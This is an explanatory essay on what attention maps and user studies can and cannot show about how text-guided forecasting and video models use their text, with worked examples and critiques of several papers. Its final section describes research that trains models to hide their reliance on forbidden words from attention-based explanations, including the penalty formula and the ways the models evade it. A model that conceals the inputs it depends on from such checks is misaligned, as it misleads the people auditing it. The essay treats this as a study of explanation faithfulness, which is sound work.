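# What attention maps and user studies can show about how prediction models use text guidance

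## Six claims hidden in the word "interpretable"

A language-conditioned prediction model takes natural-language text alongside other data, such as a time series or an image, and is designed to use both. The text might be a clinician's description of a symptom, a news summary accompanying a price series, or an instruction to a robot arm, and designers add it because it carries information the other data lack. Many designers also call the model interpretable, saying that an expert can see how it used the words, and as proof they print the input with some words shaded darker than others. But "interpretable" can mean at least six different claims about such a model, and evidence for one often has no bearing on another.

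For example, a grid operator might want to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand hour by hour. The model receives the past week's 168 hourly readings and a sentence that someone in the control room typed: "Tomorrow is a public holiday." The sentence is the guidance text, and the part of the model through which it can affect the forecast is the text pathway.

The week of readings doesn't show that tomorrow is a holiday, which can change demand considerably. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, modelled 24 European countries and explain that holidays usually reduce work and industrial activity, and therefore electricity demand. A German weekday holiday often has the load curve of a weekend. Forecasters that lack this information can make large errors. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*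 (2025) tested a neural forecaster on one energy community, a group of households that share electricity. The forecaster's daily error stayed around 10% from October to mid-December, then peaked over Christmas. On one of those days it reached 36.6% because the model overestimated demand from noon to midnight.

*Beyond Trend and Periodicity* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2024) presents a real model of this kind, TGForecaster. One of the paper's datasets pairs electricity readings with plain text giving the day of the week and whether it is a workday or a public holiday.

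### How a sentence becomes a shaded picture

The shading comes from cross-attention, a computation in the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for it.

Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The holiday sentence might give five tokens: "Tomorrow", "is", "a", "public", "holiday". Each token has an integer ID that selects one column from a large table of learned numbers. This column is the token's embedding, usually after adding a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence. Without the position vector, the network would ignore word order. Text-guided forecasters commonly pass the text through a pretrained language model at this stage, so that each token's vector can also depend on the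 neighbouring words. We call the resulting vectors $e_1, \dots, e_5$. A separate encoder turns the week of readings into a vector $x$.

Cross-attention joins the two. Training has produced three matrices and three offset vectors, and the model uses them to compute

$$q = W_q x + b_q, \qquad k_t = W_k e_t + b_k, \qquad v_t = W_v e_t + b_v .$$

The vector $q$ is the query. Each token $t$ gets a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The attention weight on token $t$ is then

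$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp\left(q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{u} \exp\left(q^\top k_u / \sqrt{d}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. This is the softmax function: the exponential makes every weight positive and the division makes them add up to 1. The $\sqrt{d}$ goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, and it is there because unscaled products work less well when the vectors are long. Finally the model takes the weighted average of the value vectors,

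$$\tilde v = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t ,$$

and later layers turn $\tilde v$, together with the encoded readings, into a forecast.

As a made-up example, if the scaled products for the five tokens are 0, −1, −1, 1 and 3, the weights are about 0.04, 0.015, 0.015, 0.11 and 0.82. An attention map displays those weights as shading, with "holiday" nearly black, "public" pale grey and the rest almost white.

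A real model produces many such rows because it runs several attention "heads" in parallel, each with its own matrices, and stacks layers of them. Somebody has to choose which rows to draw. TGForecaster's text comes as seven sentences of a weather report, so its weights fall on whole sentences, and Xu and colleagues show them layer by layer. The sentence about air pressure gets no weight in the first layer, but every output channel puts intense weight on it in the second. Readers shown only one of these layers would draw opposite conclusions about that sentence, depending on which layer they saw.

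What an attention map shows also depends on which side supplies the query. *TimeMKG* (2025) describes the arrangement above, with numbers as the query and text as the keys and values, although its printed formula reverses these roles. If the text supplies the query, the weights are spread over stretches of the numerical history, so the map highlights hours instead of words. TGForecaster also contains a block of this kind.

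In the formulas, the attention weights depend only on the query and the keys. The model passes a weighted average of the values on to the forecast, but an attention map shows only the weights. If all five value vectors were equal, the average would be the same whatever the weights were.

### The claims, one at a time

Someone who calls the holiday forecaster interpretable could mean any of the following.

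1. The text pathway improves accuracy.
2. The output depends on what the text says.
3. The highlighted tokens are the ones it depends on.
4. The model uses those words in the sense experts give them.
5. Experts find the display sensible or helpful.
6. The display lets experts predict, correct or learn something.

Testing claim 1 requires only a comparison of errors with and without the text. Xu and colleagues ran one on their weather data and found a large gain. At the longest forecast horizon, TGForecaster had a mean squared error of 0.272 with the news text and 0.432 without it. How far this gain also supports claim 2 depends on when the text arrives. A weather report accompanies every forecast in that dataset, so its presence carries no information, and the wording is the most likely explanation for the gain, though extra parameters can lower error too. In a control room where someone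 types a sentence only before holidays, the presence of a sentence could account for the whole gain.

To test claim 2, content sensitivity, the operator has to change what the text says and hold everything else fixed. For example, the operator can give the model the same week of readings with the text "Tomorrow is an ordinary working day" and see whether the forecast changes. This is an intervention test, which changes part of the input or computation and then measures the output. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on one sample, swapping the weather reports for the second and fourth forecast days. The predicted rain moved to the fourth day and the second turned clear. This is the right kind of test, but one sample is very little evidence.

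Claim 3 is the one that an attention map alone seems to establish. One can test it by deleting "holiday" and "is" separately and checking whether deleting "holiday" moves the forecast more. In TGForecaster's map, the air-pressure channel puts all its third-layer weight on the air-pressure sentence, and the channels for air density and carbon dioxide lean towards that sentence in the second layer. Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that the model can discern relationships among the channels. They may be right, but deleting the pressure sentence and measuring how far each channel's forecast shifts would be better evidence than the map. In their conclusion, which is more guarded than their appendix, they write that the model "does not fully comprehend the semantics of the text", and they give automatically extracting correlations among channels as an example of what it cannot do.

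A tidy attention map can mislead. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) studies a model that forecasts electricity demand in Panama. The model uses no text but has the same attention mechanism. A vector that summarises past demand queries 24 tokens, one for each hour of the coming day, and each token holds weather figures and calendar entries, including holidays. The most heavily weighted hour did not show where the model placed the day's peak. Over 31 test days, the forecast missed the true peak hour by a median of 0 hours, while the attention maximum missed it by a median of 5 and never matched it. The weights around the model's own predicted peak were only 1.11 times what a uniform spread would give.

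The map was far from random, though. The daily attention profiles correlated with their overall average at 0.83, and when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the future weather figures with training averages, the profile went almost flat. The map was stable and responded to the input, but the obvious reading of it was still wrong. They add that this was to be expected, since a single query serves the whole 24-hour forecast and the tokens describe weather and calendar, not demand. The result comes from one dataset and one architecture, and the size of the gap varied with the random start of training (median 4.5, 6 and 1 hours in three runs), but it shows that such a gap can occur in a forecaster that works. The flattened profile is also not enough to establish claim 2, because a map that changes with the sentence shows the operator only that the attention weights have changed, and any change in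 the forecast has to be measured separately.

Claim 4 requires more than dependence on the right word. To someone who plans power supply, the effect of a holiday depends on when and where it falls. Zimmermann and Ziel note that Labour Day in 2016 fell on a Sunday and barely reduced German load, because demand was already low, and that demand may rise on holidays in areas with heavy tourism. A model that learned to subtract 15% whenever "holiday" appears would pass the tests for claims 2 and 3. But it would also subtract 15% when the holiday fell on a Sunday, and it might do the same for "Tomorrow is not a public holiday". Testing claim 4 means writing sentences whose correct effect an expert can state in advance, then comparing that effect with the model's response. Models may well fail this test, because each holiday occurs about once a year and several years of data contain only a handful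 of examples of each.

The last two claims are about people. Testing claim 5 requires asking experts what they think of the map, while testing claim 6 requires giving them a task that uses the map and scoring the results.

### A satisfied engineer and an ignored sentence

The formulas show how claim 5 can hold while claim 2 fails. In the earlier control room example, staff type a sentence only on the eve of a holiday. On other days the field is empty and the model skips the cross-attention step. Every sentence in the training data is therefore followed by a day of low demand, so a model can ignore the wording and fit the data just as well.

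Training could then end with a value matrix $W_v$ of all zeros. Every token's value becomes the same offset vector $b_v$, and since the weights add up to 1,

$$\tilde v = \sum_t \alpha_t b_v = b_v ,$$

whatever the words are. Later layers convert $b_v$ into a lower daytime forecast. Claim 1 holds, because on holidays the forecast with the sentence beats the forecast without it. Claim 2 fails completely. Type "Tomorrow is an ordinary working day" and the model makes the same cut.

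The software can still draw the attention weights, but they have no effect on this model's output, so training can't correct them and they can be highest on any word. Suppose the weight on "holiday" is 0.82. An engineer with long experience of holiday load would see the darkest shading on the word she expected. She would sincerely say so on a questionnaire, for this holiday and the next ten, so claim 5 holds.

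This construction is extreme, since no trained network will have a value matrix of exact zeros. But value vectors for "holiday" and "working" that are close to each other give nearly the same result.

Claims 3 and 4 fail along with claim 2, because asking which words an output depends on makes no sense if it depends on none of them. The engineer could discover the problem by testing claim 6. If she sketches the forecast for the working-day sentence before seeing it, she will draw a normal weekday, which will not match the actual forecast.

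### Faithful, plausible, simulatable, insightful

Researchers call the two properties that differed in the control room "faithfulness" and "plausibility". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. For a prediction model, faithfulness means that the explanation matches what the model computed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful. Claim 3 is about faithfulness, while claim 5 is mostly about plausibility.

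Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map, such as an attention map, as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and this claim can be false. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights usually identify those parts correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people's judgement of an explanation cannot count as evidence of its faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The engineer's approval reflects what she knows about holidays, and she has no independent access to $W_v$.

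They also argue that better user performance proves nothing about faithfulness. Their example is a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions. But every highlight misstates what the model relied on, so claim 6 holds and claim 3 fails. They admit the case is artificial, but any correlation between how good the highlights look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect. A successful user study therefore cannot replace a deletion test.

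Faithfulness is still a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information about the model, so a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation and the model disagree. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular task and set of inputs. That seems the useful question for the grid operator. A map may be good enough if it matches the computation on the fifty sentences that staff actually type, even if it fails on oddly worded ones.

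Claim 6 uses the term simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs after seeing its explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two ways to measure it. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must state the model's output, regardless of the true answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and must say what would have to change to produce a different one. For the holiday model, that could mean asking the engineer which words she would change to restore a normal weekday curve, though in the control room of the last example, no change to the words would restore it.

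Insight is knowledge or an ability that an expert gains from an explanation and that a test confirms. Doshi-Velez and Kim come close to this definition when they propose judging an explanation by whether it leads to "better identification of errors, new facts, or less discrimination". The test is the demanding requirement. If the engineer concludes from a set of attention maps that the phrase "school holiday" signals lower evening demand, she has a hypothesis. It becomes insight about demand if the load data confirm it, and insight about the model if changing the phrase changes the forecast.

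### Who checks, and on whom

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations into three levels, and the labels are still in use.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real experts on the real task. A simplified or partial version of the task still counts, as long as domain experts perform it. For the holiday model, load planners would schedule generation with and without the map.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Volunteers might look at pairs of maps and choose the better one, or try the simulation tasks just described.
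- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. It scores a formal stand-in for explanation quality, such as how few words the map highlights. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once studies with people have already validated the type of model in question.

The levels classify studies by who took part and what they did, not by which claim was tested. Volunteers who choose the nicer of two maps supply evidence for something like claim 5, while volunteers who predict the output supply evidence for claim 6, yet both studies sit on the human-grounded level. An expert's rating of a map, such as clinicians give in some medical studies, is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the expert performs no task. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the evaluation should generally match the claimed contribution, so a paper claiming that experts gain insight from its maps needs a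 study at the most demanding level. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, reports that researchers in that field rarely run such studies because they take a long time and apply to only one application.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to estimate how few papers in the field include a study with people. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 also contained terms that suggested evaluation by people, such as "user interview" or "human feedback". The team excluded 16 as off topic and checked the other 237 by hand. They found that 128 included some kind of human study, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

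That figure is probably too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so the 253 papers it found exclude any that mention their user study only in the body. It also required "human" or "user" just before a word like "evaluation", "test" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with radiologists" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people.

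Ten may not be the upper limit. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five evaluated its method with users. The two counts cover different sets of papers, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap between 0.7% and 20% suggests that the true rate is poorly known. By either count, a large majority of papers include no test on people.

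The 128 studies that did involve people varied widely in what they measured. Suh and colleagues found that many only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the new method and an alternative with visible flaws, such as grammatical errors. The engineer in the control room would have answered yes to the first question, even though her model makes the same forecast whatever she types. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and a number relied on two or three domain experts.

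## Published systems that offer attention maps and selected examples as proof

Papers without a user study often print an attention map or a few worked examples instead. The value of this evidence depends on how the map relates to the forecast and how the researchers chose the examples.

### Dr. Song and the holiday words

*MulTiCast* (Park, Han and Chung, 2026) presents a website that forecasts from numbers, images and text together. Users pick a benchmark dataset, such as electricity demand in five Australian states, or upload their own. They select a stretch of the series as input and can switch the image and the text on or off. The site plots the forecast against what happened. It also displays attention maps next to the plot, including one that shades individual words of the text.

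The paper explains the maps through an invented user, Dr. Song, a data scientist at an energy company. He selects the Australian data and finds that the forecast with images and text captures seasonal spikes better than the forecast from numbers alone. He then sees in the maps that the model focused on descriptors of the holiday season, "confirming that it leveraged contextual cues rather than simple extrapolation". A fictional reading of a map can't confirm anything about the model, though invented users are a common way to introduce an interface and few readers would expect a user study in a three-page demonstration paper. This reading also probably couldn't happen as written.

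The site runs a forecasting model from an earlier paper, *UniCast* by Park, Han and Hovy (2025). The model's text input is one fixed description per dataset. The description for the Australian data is "Half-hourly electricity demand data across five Australian states", which has no holiday words to highlight. The website may use a longer description, but any fixed description is the same for every input, so it can't show whether tomorrow is a holiday. A later version of the paper replaces the fixed description with a new one for each input window, written by a language model. That language model is given only the numbers and a request to describe trend and seasonality, so any mention of a holiday would be a guess.

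Park and colleagues also make the general claim that their maps "reflect actual model behavior rather than post-hoc approximations", because the maps come directly from the model's attention tensors, the arrays that hold its attention weights. Some explanation methods approximate a model by fitting a second, simpler one to imitate it, and the imitation can be wrong about what the original computed. Reading the tensor avoids that error, so if the display gives 0.82 for "holiday", some layer computed 0.82.

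That settles where the number came from, but not what it did to the forecast. The control-room model that ignored its sentence also computed real weights, and they had no effect on its output. For a single attention layer, a little algebra shows what is missing from the map. Let $m_t$ be the weighted average of the value vectors of all tokens except $t$, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. If we delete token $t$ and leave the other embeddings unchanged, the layer's output changes by

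$$\alpha_t \,(m_t - v_t).$$

The attention tensor contains only the weight $\alpha_t$. It doesn't contain $m_t - v_t$, the difference between the other tokens' average value and this token's value, and it doesn't show what later layers do with the change. In the made-up holiday example, "holiday" had a weight of 0.82 and "public" had 0.11. Deleting "public" would still shift the average more than deleting "holiday" if the value vector of "public" were at least 7.5 times as far from the other tokens' average as that of "holiday" is.

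Park and colleagues don't specify which tensor the website displays, and this also matters. The later version of *UniCast* prints maps of the attention inside the text encoder, the language model that turns the words into vectors. These weights describe how the words combine with one another before the forecasting model receives them. In the original design, the text encoder never receives the numerical data. With a fixed description, its map would therefore be the same whatever the data, and whether or not the forecasting model used the text. A map of the forecasting model's own attention to the text could at least vary with the data.

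The MulTiCast demonstration therefore supports none of the six claims by itself, though its on/off switches let users test claim 1, that text improves accuracy, on their own data. The earlier paper supports claim 1, because adding the text in one configuration cut the mean squared error on the Australian data from 0.70 to 0.56. But the text was a constant sentence, which can't describe particular days, so the extra trainable parameters are a likelier reason for the gain than the sentence's content.

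### Changing the instruction in TextOCVP

*TextOCVP* (Villar-Corrales, Plepi and Behnke, 2025) describes a model that receives one picture and a sentence and predicts the video that follows. The paper uses two simulated datasets. CATER shows simple 3D shapes on a table, with captions such as "the large purple rubber cone is picked up and placed to (2, 3)". CLIPort shows a robot arm that puts a coloured block into a coloured bowl.

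The model first splits the picture into "slots", vectors each meant to represent one object. To predict the next frame, it updates the slots in eight layers. In each layer, the slots exchange information, and then each slot acts as a query over the words of the sentence. A decoder turns the updated slots into a frame and a mask for each object, which marks the pixels that object occupies. The model repeats these steps frame by frame.

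The paper's section on interpretability consists of attention maps from CATER. The slots of objects named in the caption put high weight on the words for their action or destination. For a rotating red cube, one attention head concentrates on the word for its size, another on its shape and another on its motion. Villar-Corrales and colleagues conclude that the maps provide a degree of interpretability by "revealing which parts of text influence each object representation", but a map of weights can't show influence. Eight layers with eight heads each produce 64 rows of weights per object for every predicted frame. The close-up of the red cube shows only four heads, so readers can't tell whether the others have equally clear patterns.

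The paper has much better evidence under a different heading, "controllability", where the team kept the starting picture, changed the sentence and looked at the predicted video. In one CATER scene with two nearly identical purple cones, the model moved the cones as each instruction specified.

They also measured success rates, reported in an appendix. For each of 100 CLIPort scenes, they wrote three new instructions with a different target bowl. A prediction counted as a success if the arm stayed close to the correct block for several frames and the block ended up close to the named bowl. The success rate was 0.83 with the original instructions and 0.86, 0.80 and 0.81 with the three changed sets, averaged over five runs.

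A model that ignored the name of the bowl would predict the same video for all four instructions. The block can end up in only one bowl, so if the instructions name four different bowls, such a model could succeed at most 25% of the time. The observed average was about 82%. This is good evidence for claim 2, that the output depends on what the text says. It also supports a small part of claim 4, that the model uses words in their proper sense, because the instruction fixes in advance which colour of bowl the block must end up in.

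The exact rate is less certain. The scoring relies on masks from the model's own decoder, so a block could count as correctly placed even if it is blurred or missing in the picture. The masks are also rough. Over nine predicted frames, their overlap with the true object outlines scored 0.573 on a scale from 0 to 1, while copying the first frame's masks scored 0.540. Villar-Corrales and colleagues also don't state what distance counts as close, and they call the test an initial attempt. Rough masks alone seem unlikely to explain the rise from 25% to 82%, but having a separate program or a person judge the finished frames would give a more trustworthy number.

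A second experiment is weaker evidence about how the model uses words than it may seem. The team tested captions with colours that never appeared in training captions, such as pink and orange, and found that the visual error (LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look) rose only from 0.062 to 0.066. But this error covers only the first nine frames of a task that takes about fifty, so a model could score well and still head for the wrong bowl later.

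The paper does not test claim 3, that the highlighted words are the ones the output depends on. The maps come from CATER and the count comes from CLIPort, with a different version of the model for each dataset. To connect them, the team would have to swap highlighted and unhighlighted words in the captions used for the maps. The paper does support claim 1, since a related model without text had about twice the visual error on CATER (0.078 against 0.036). It includes no test with people, so it has no evidence on claims 5 and 6.

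### Yellow highlights and two good curves

The text that accompanies a time series is often missing or irrelevant. *Text Reinforcement for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model rewrite it. In the paper's system, TeR-TSF, the language model receives the past numbers, some summary statistics and any available text, and writes new text for the forecasting model. During training it writes two versions, a reward formula scores both, and the training step makes text like the higher-scoring one more likely. The reward combines the forecast's accuracy with the share of keywords from a fixed list, such as "peak" and "seasonality", that appear in the text.

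Su and colleagues' case study has two examples, one from health data and one from a domain called "social good". Each compares the true values with forecasts from numbers alone, numbers plus the original text, and numbers plus the rewritten text. The forecast with rewritten text fits best in both. The rewritten text appears beside the curves, with phrases about change over time highlighted in yellow. Su and colleagues write that these findings confirm that the method produces high-quality text and "reliably improves prediction accuracy".

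The yellow highlighting marks phrases by their meaning and isn't based on any measurement of the model, though it resembles an attention map. The forecasting model has no weight per word to display, because it averages the vectors of all the tokens equally and uses the average as a query over the numerical history. The highlighted phrases appear in the text partly because training rewarded such vocabulary. Their presence shows that training changed the language model's writing, but it doesn't show whether the forecasting model uses them.

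Su and colleagues average token vectors from the embedding layer of a language model, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its neighbours. If the model works as their equations describe, "a rise before a fall" and "a fall before a rise" have the same average and lead to the same forecast. This is a serious obstacle to claim 4, because the text is supposed to describe patterns over time.

The table of average errors is better evidence than the case study. Across eight domains, the mean squared error was 0.771 with numbers alone, 0.768 with the original text and 0.631 with the rewritten text, which had the lowest error in every domain. That supports claim 1. There is also slight evidence for claim 2, because the error rose to 0.953 when the language model rewrote the text without reward training, so the wording seems to matter. However, the forecasting model also trains on the new text in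 each round, so the wording isn't the only difference between these results. Su and colleagues don't report a test that changes only the text. Claims 3, 5 and 6 have no support here.

In the same table, adding the original text made the average squared error worse in four of the eight domains (agriculture, climate, energy and environment). Su and colleagues' two examples both come from the other four, and in both, the forecast that used the original text beat the one from numbers alone. They also present these examples as evidence that the text helps, which can mislead because the examples leave out the domains where it made forecasts worse on average. The selection could easily be chance, since two domains drawn at random would both come from the favourable half about 21% of the time. Su and colleagues give no rule for choosing the examples, so a reader can't tell whether it was.

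### What one example can prove

A single example is enough to show that something is possible. The two purple cones show that TextOCVP can tell apart objects that look almost the same, regardless of how the team found the scene. One example can also refute a universal claim. A single forecast that gets worse with text disproves the claim that adding text always helps. An example can also suggest a hypothesis to test on other data, such as that mentions of seasonality improve health forecasts.

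"Reliably" is a claim about a rate, and a few successes say very little about rates even when the cases are random. Suppose $n$ randomly drawn cases all succeed. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 .$$

For two cases $p$ is 78%, for ten it is 26%, and it takes about thirty to get below 10%.

If the researchers picked the cases, even this weak bound disappears. Suppose the three forecasts in the TeR-TSF figure were equally good, so that chance alone decided their ranking in any window. The order in the figure (rewritten text best, original text second, numbers alone last) would appear in one window out of six. Someone who looked through twenty separate windows would find at least one such case 97% of the time, and someone who looked through twenty in each domain would find one in both 95% of the time. The health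 test set covers about 280 weeks, so there are many windows to choose from. Nothing suggests that Su and colleagues searched like this, and their average errors show that the forecasts were not equally good. But the figure would look the same either way, so it adds almost nothing to the table of average errors. Selection doesn't require bad faith, because anyone who wants a clear illustration will tend to pick a case where the method worked.

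### A case study that carries more weight

Researchers can fix much of this with little extra work. Before looking at the results, they should decide how to choose the cases, either at random or by a rule that they publish. For a forecasting model, one such rule is to rank all test windows by how much the text reduced the error and print those at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so that readers see a poor case, a typical one and a good one.

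A case study should include failures and state how many cases were examined. The published TextOCVP rate, for example, includes the roughly 18% of predictions that missed. An attention map could also be most useful when the model fails. But if the map shades "holiday" just as neatly when the forecast is badly wrong as when it is right, it won't help anyone catch the error.

Before experts see the map, they should write down which words they expect to matter and in which direction those words should move the forecast, because almost any shading looks reasonable afterwards. Dr. Song could take dark shading on "electricity" as a sign that the model had recognised the subject, or on "half-hourly" as a sign that it had recognised the frequency. If he had read the description first, he would have noticed that it didn't mention holidays. A useful control is to compare the expert's notes with maps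 from other, randomly chosen cases as well. If the notes match those maps equally well, the agreement is not evidence about the original case.

Even if researchers sample the cases carefully, agreement between attention maps and expectations is only evidence of plausibility, so claims 2 and 3 still need intervention tests.

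## Experiments on whether attention weights explain a prediction

In 2019, when attention maps were already a common way to explain a model, several groups tested them on text classifiers, which sort a text into one of a few classes. Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work, but the classifiers' attention layers also turned a text into a weighted average, so the dispute still bears on claim 3, that the highlighted tokens are the ones the output depends on.

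### Two maps for one output

Jain and Wallace (2019) opened the dispute by arguing that attention is not explanation. They used eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) describe Jain and Wallace's two main experiments.

In one experiment, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance. These included gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. These measures agreed well with each other, but attention did not correlate strongly with them.

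In the other experiment, Jain and Wallace froze a trained network and changed only its attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they found many. In a film review containing the words "brilliant and moving performances", the replacement weights were all on one arbitrary word, yet the model still gave a probability of more than 99.8% that the review was positive. They concluded that if very different maps fit the same prediction, the model's own map can't be relied on as a faithful explanation.

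A small example shows why such maps are easy to find. Suppose a text has three tokens, and their values are single numbers, 2, 2 and 8. Then

$$0.6\times 2+0.2\times 2+0.2\times 8=3.2, \qquad 0.2\times 2+0.6\times 2+0.2\times 8=3.2 .$$

Both sets of weights produce the same output, but the first gives a map with token 1 darkest and the second a map with token 2 darkest. Three weights that must add up to 1 and produce a given output number can still vary in one direction. The film reviews had 179 tokens on average, and the weights for a review of that length can vary in 177 independent directions.

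The example also shows a second problem, which is that the darkest token may not contribute the most to the output. Under the first set of weights, token 1 has three times the weight of token 3, but it contributes only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the output, while token 3 contributes 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. This would be true even if these were the only possible weights.

### Erasing the heaviest items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, kept the trained weights and erased items, which were words in some models and sentences in others. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. To erase an item, they set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the other attention weights to add up to 1, and ran the classification layer again.

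Serrano and Smith found that erasing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random item. Where it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. This is evidence that attention weights indicate which items matter to the output. But in the vast majority of texts, erasing the highest-weighted item did not change the predicted class, even in models that typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because the evidence for a class is spread across the text. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

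They therefore erased items one at a time, starting with the one with the largest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks items by importance, this should take few deletions. The attention order often took fewer deletions than a random order, but an order based on gradients took fewer still. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between neighbouring items before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient order took fewer deletions than the attention order outnumbered those where it took more by at least 1.6 to 1.

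In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. Much of the problem therefore seems to arise before the attention layer. A recurrent network spreads information from each word over the vectors of the surrounding words, so a high weight on one position isn't necessarily a high weight on the word there. Text-guided forecasters that pass their text through a pretrained language model probably have the same problem.

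### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiment convincing, but they objected to the replacement weights because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for every text and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an attention map can be an explanation without being the only one. They proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent classifiers.

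One test is to retrain the model with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On a news dataset, this lowered F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) only from 0.964 to 0.960. A map of learned weights can hardly explain a model's success if the model does nearly as well without them. Developers of text-guided forecasters could easily run this test.

Another test trains the same model several times from different random starts. On a task about diabetes in hospital records, the maps for patients without the diagnosis varied a great deal between ordinary runs. On a set of short film reviews (SST), the maps were much more stable. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the variation on the diabetes task to make Jain and Wallace's divergent maps less impressive. That variation is also a problem for anyone reading one of the diabetes maps, because the word with the most weight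 may depend on the random start.

Their third test trains a complete rival model instead of replacing weights by hand. For each text, the training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the rival and $b$ the original. TVD measures how far their predictions differ and KL how far their attention weights differ, so the rival learns to make the same predictions with a different map. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the maps further apart. The rivals were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's replacements, but they existed. On the longer film reviews from IMDb, one rival matched the original's F1 while its maps were, on average, 0.405 away from the original's on a scale that ends at 0.693.

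The last test uses the attention weights to guide a simpler network that scores each word without using the words around it. If the weights mark informative words, the simpler network should predict well with them.

| Task (F1) | Original model | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
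| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST reviews | 0.831 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The original's weights were much better guides than the rival's on three of the four tasks. The table supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the words. Specifically, it learns which words go with which label. They call this a measure of importance "which is not model-dependent", but claim 3 is about what one particular model computed.

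The IMDb row also has evidence for the other side. The rival whose weights scored 0.700 as a guide reached an F1 of 0.905 as a classifier. So a model can be as accurate as the original while its attention map highlights words that are of little use by themselves. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such rivals should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

### Training a model to hide the words it uses

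Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built models whose maps are misleading on purpose. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task, such as "he", "she", "Mr." and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\Bigl(1-\sum_{t\in\mathcal I}\alpha_t\Bigr),$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of forbidden tokens. The penalty is zero when these tokens get no attention and grows without limit as they take all of it. Nothing in it stops the model from using the words.

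In one task, models had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data that Pruthi and colleagues had altered to make gender a strong clue. An ordinary model with attention directly over the words put 51.4% of its attention weight on gender words and was right 96.3% of the time. When training penalised attention to those words, their weight fell to 1.3% and accuracy was 96.2%. A model trained without access to gender words reached only 93.8%, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using them.

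A second task gives clearer evidence because the label depended only on the pronouns in the text. A recurrent model trained with the penalty put practically no attention weight on the pronouns but still classified every test case correctly. Without pronouns, its accuracy was 63.3%.

Pruthi and colleagues found that the models did this in several ways. Recurrent models moved the information into neighbouring words. Models that couldn't do that tended to enlarge the vectors of the forbidden words. In the three-token example, cutting the weight of token 3 from 0.2 to 0.02 and raising its value from 8 to 80 would leave its contribution at 1.6, but its shading would almost disappear.

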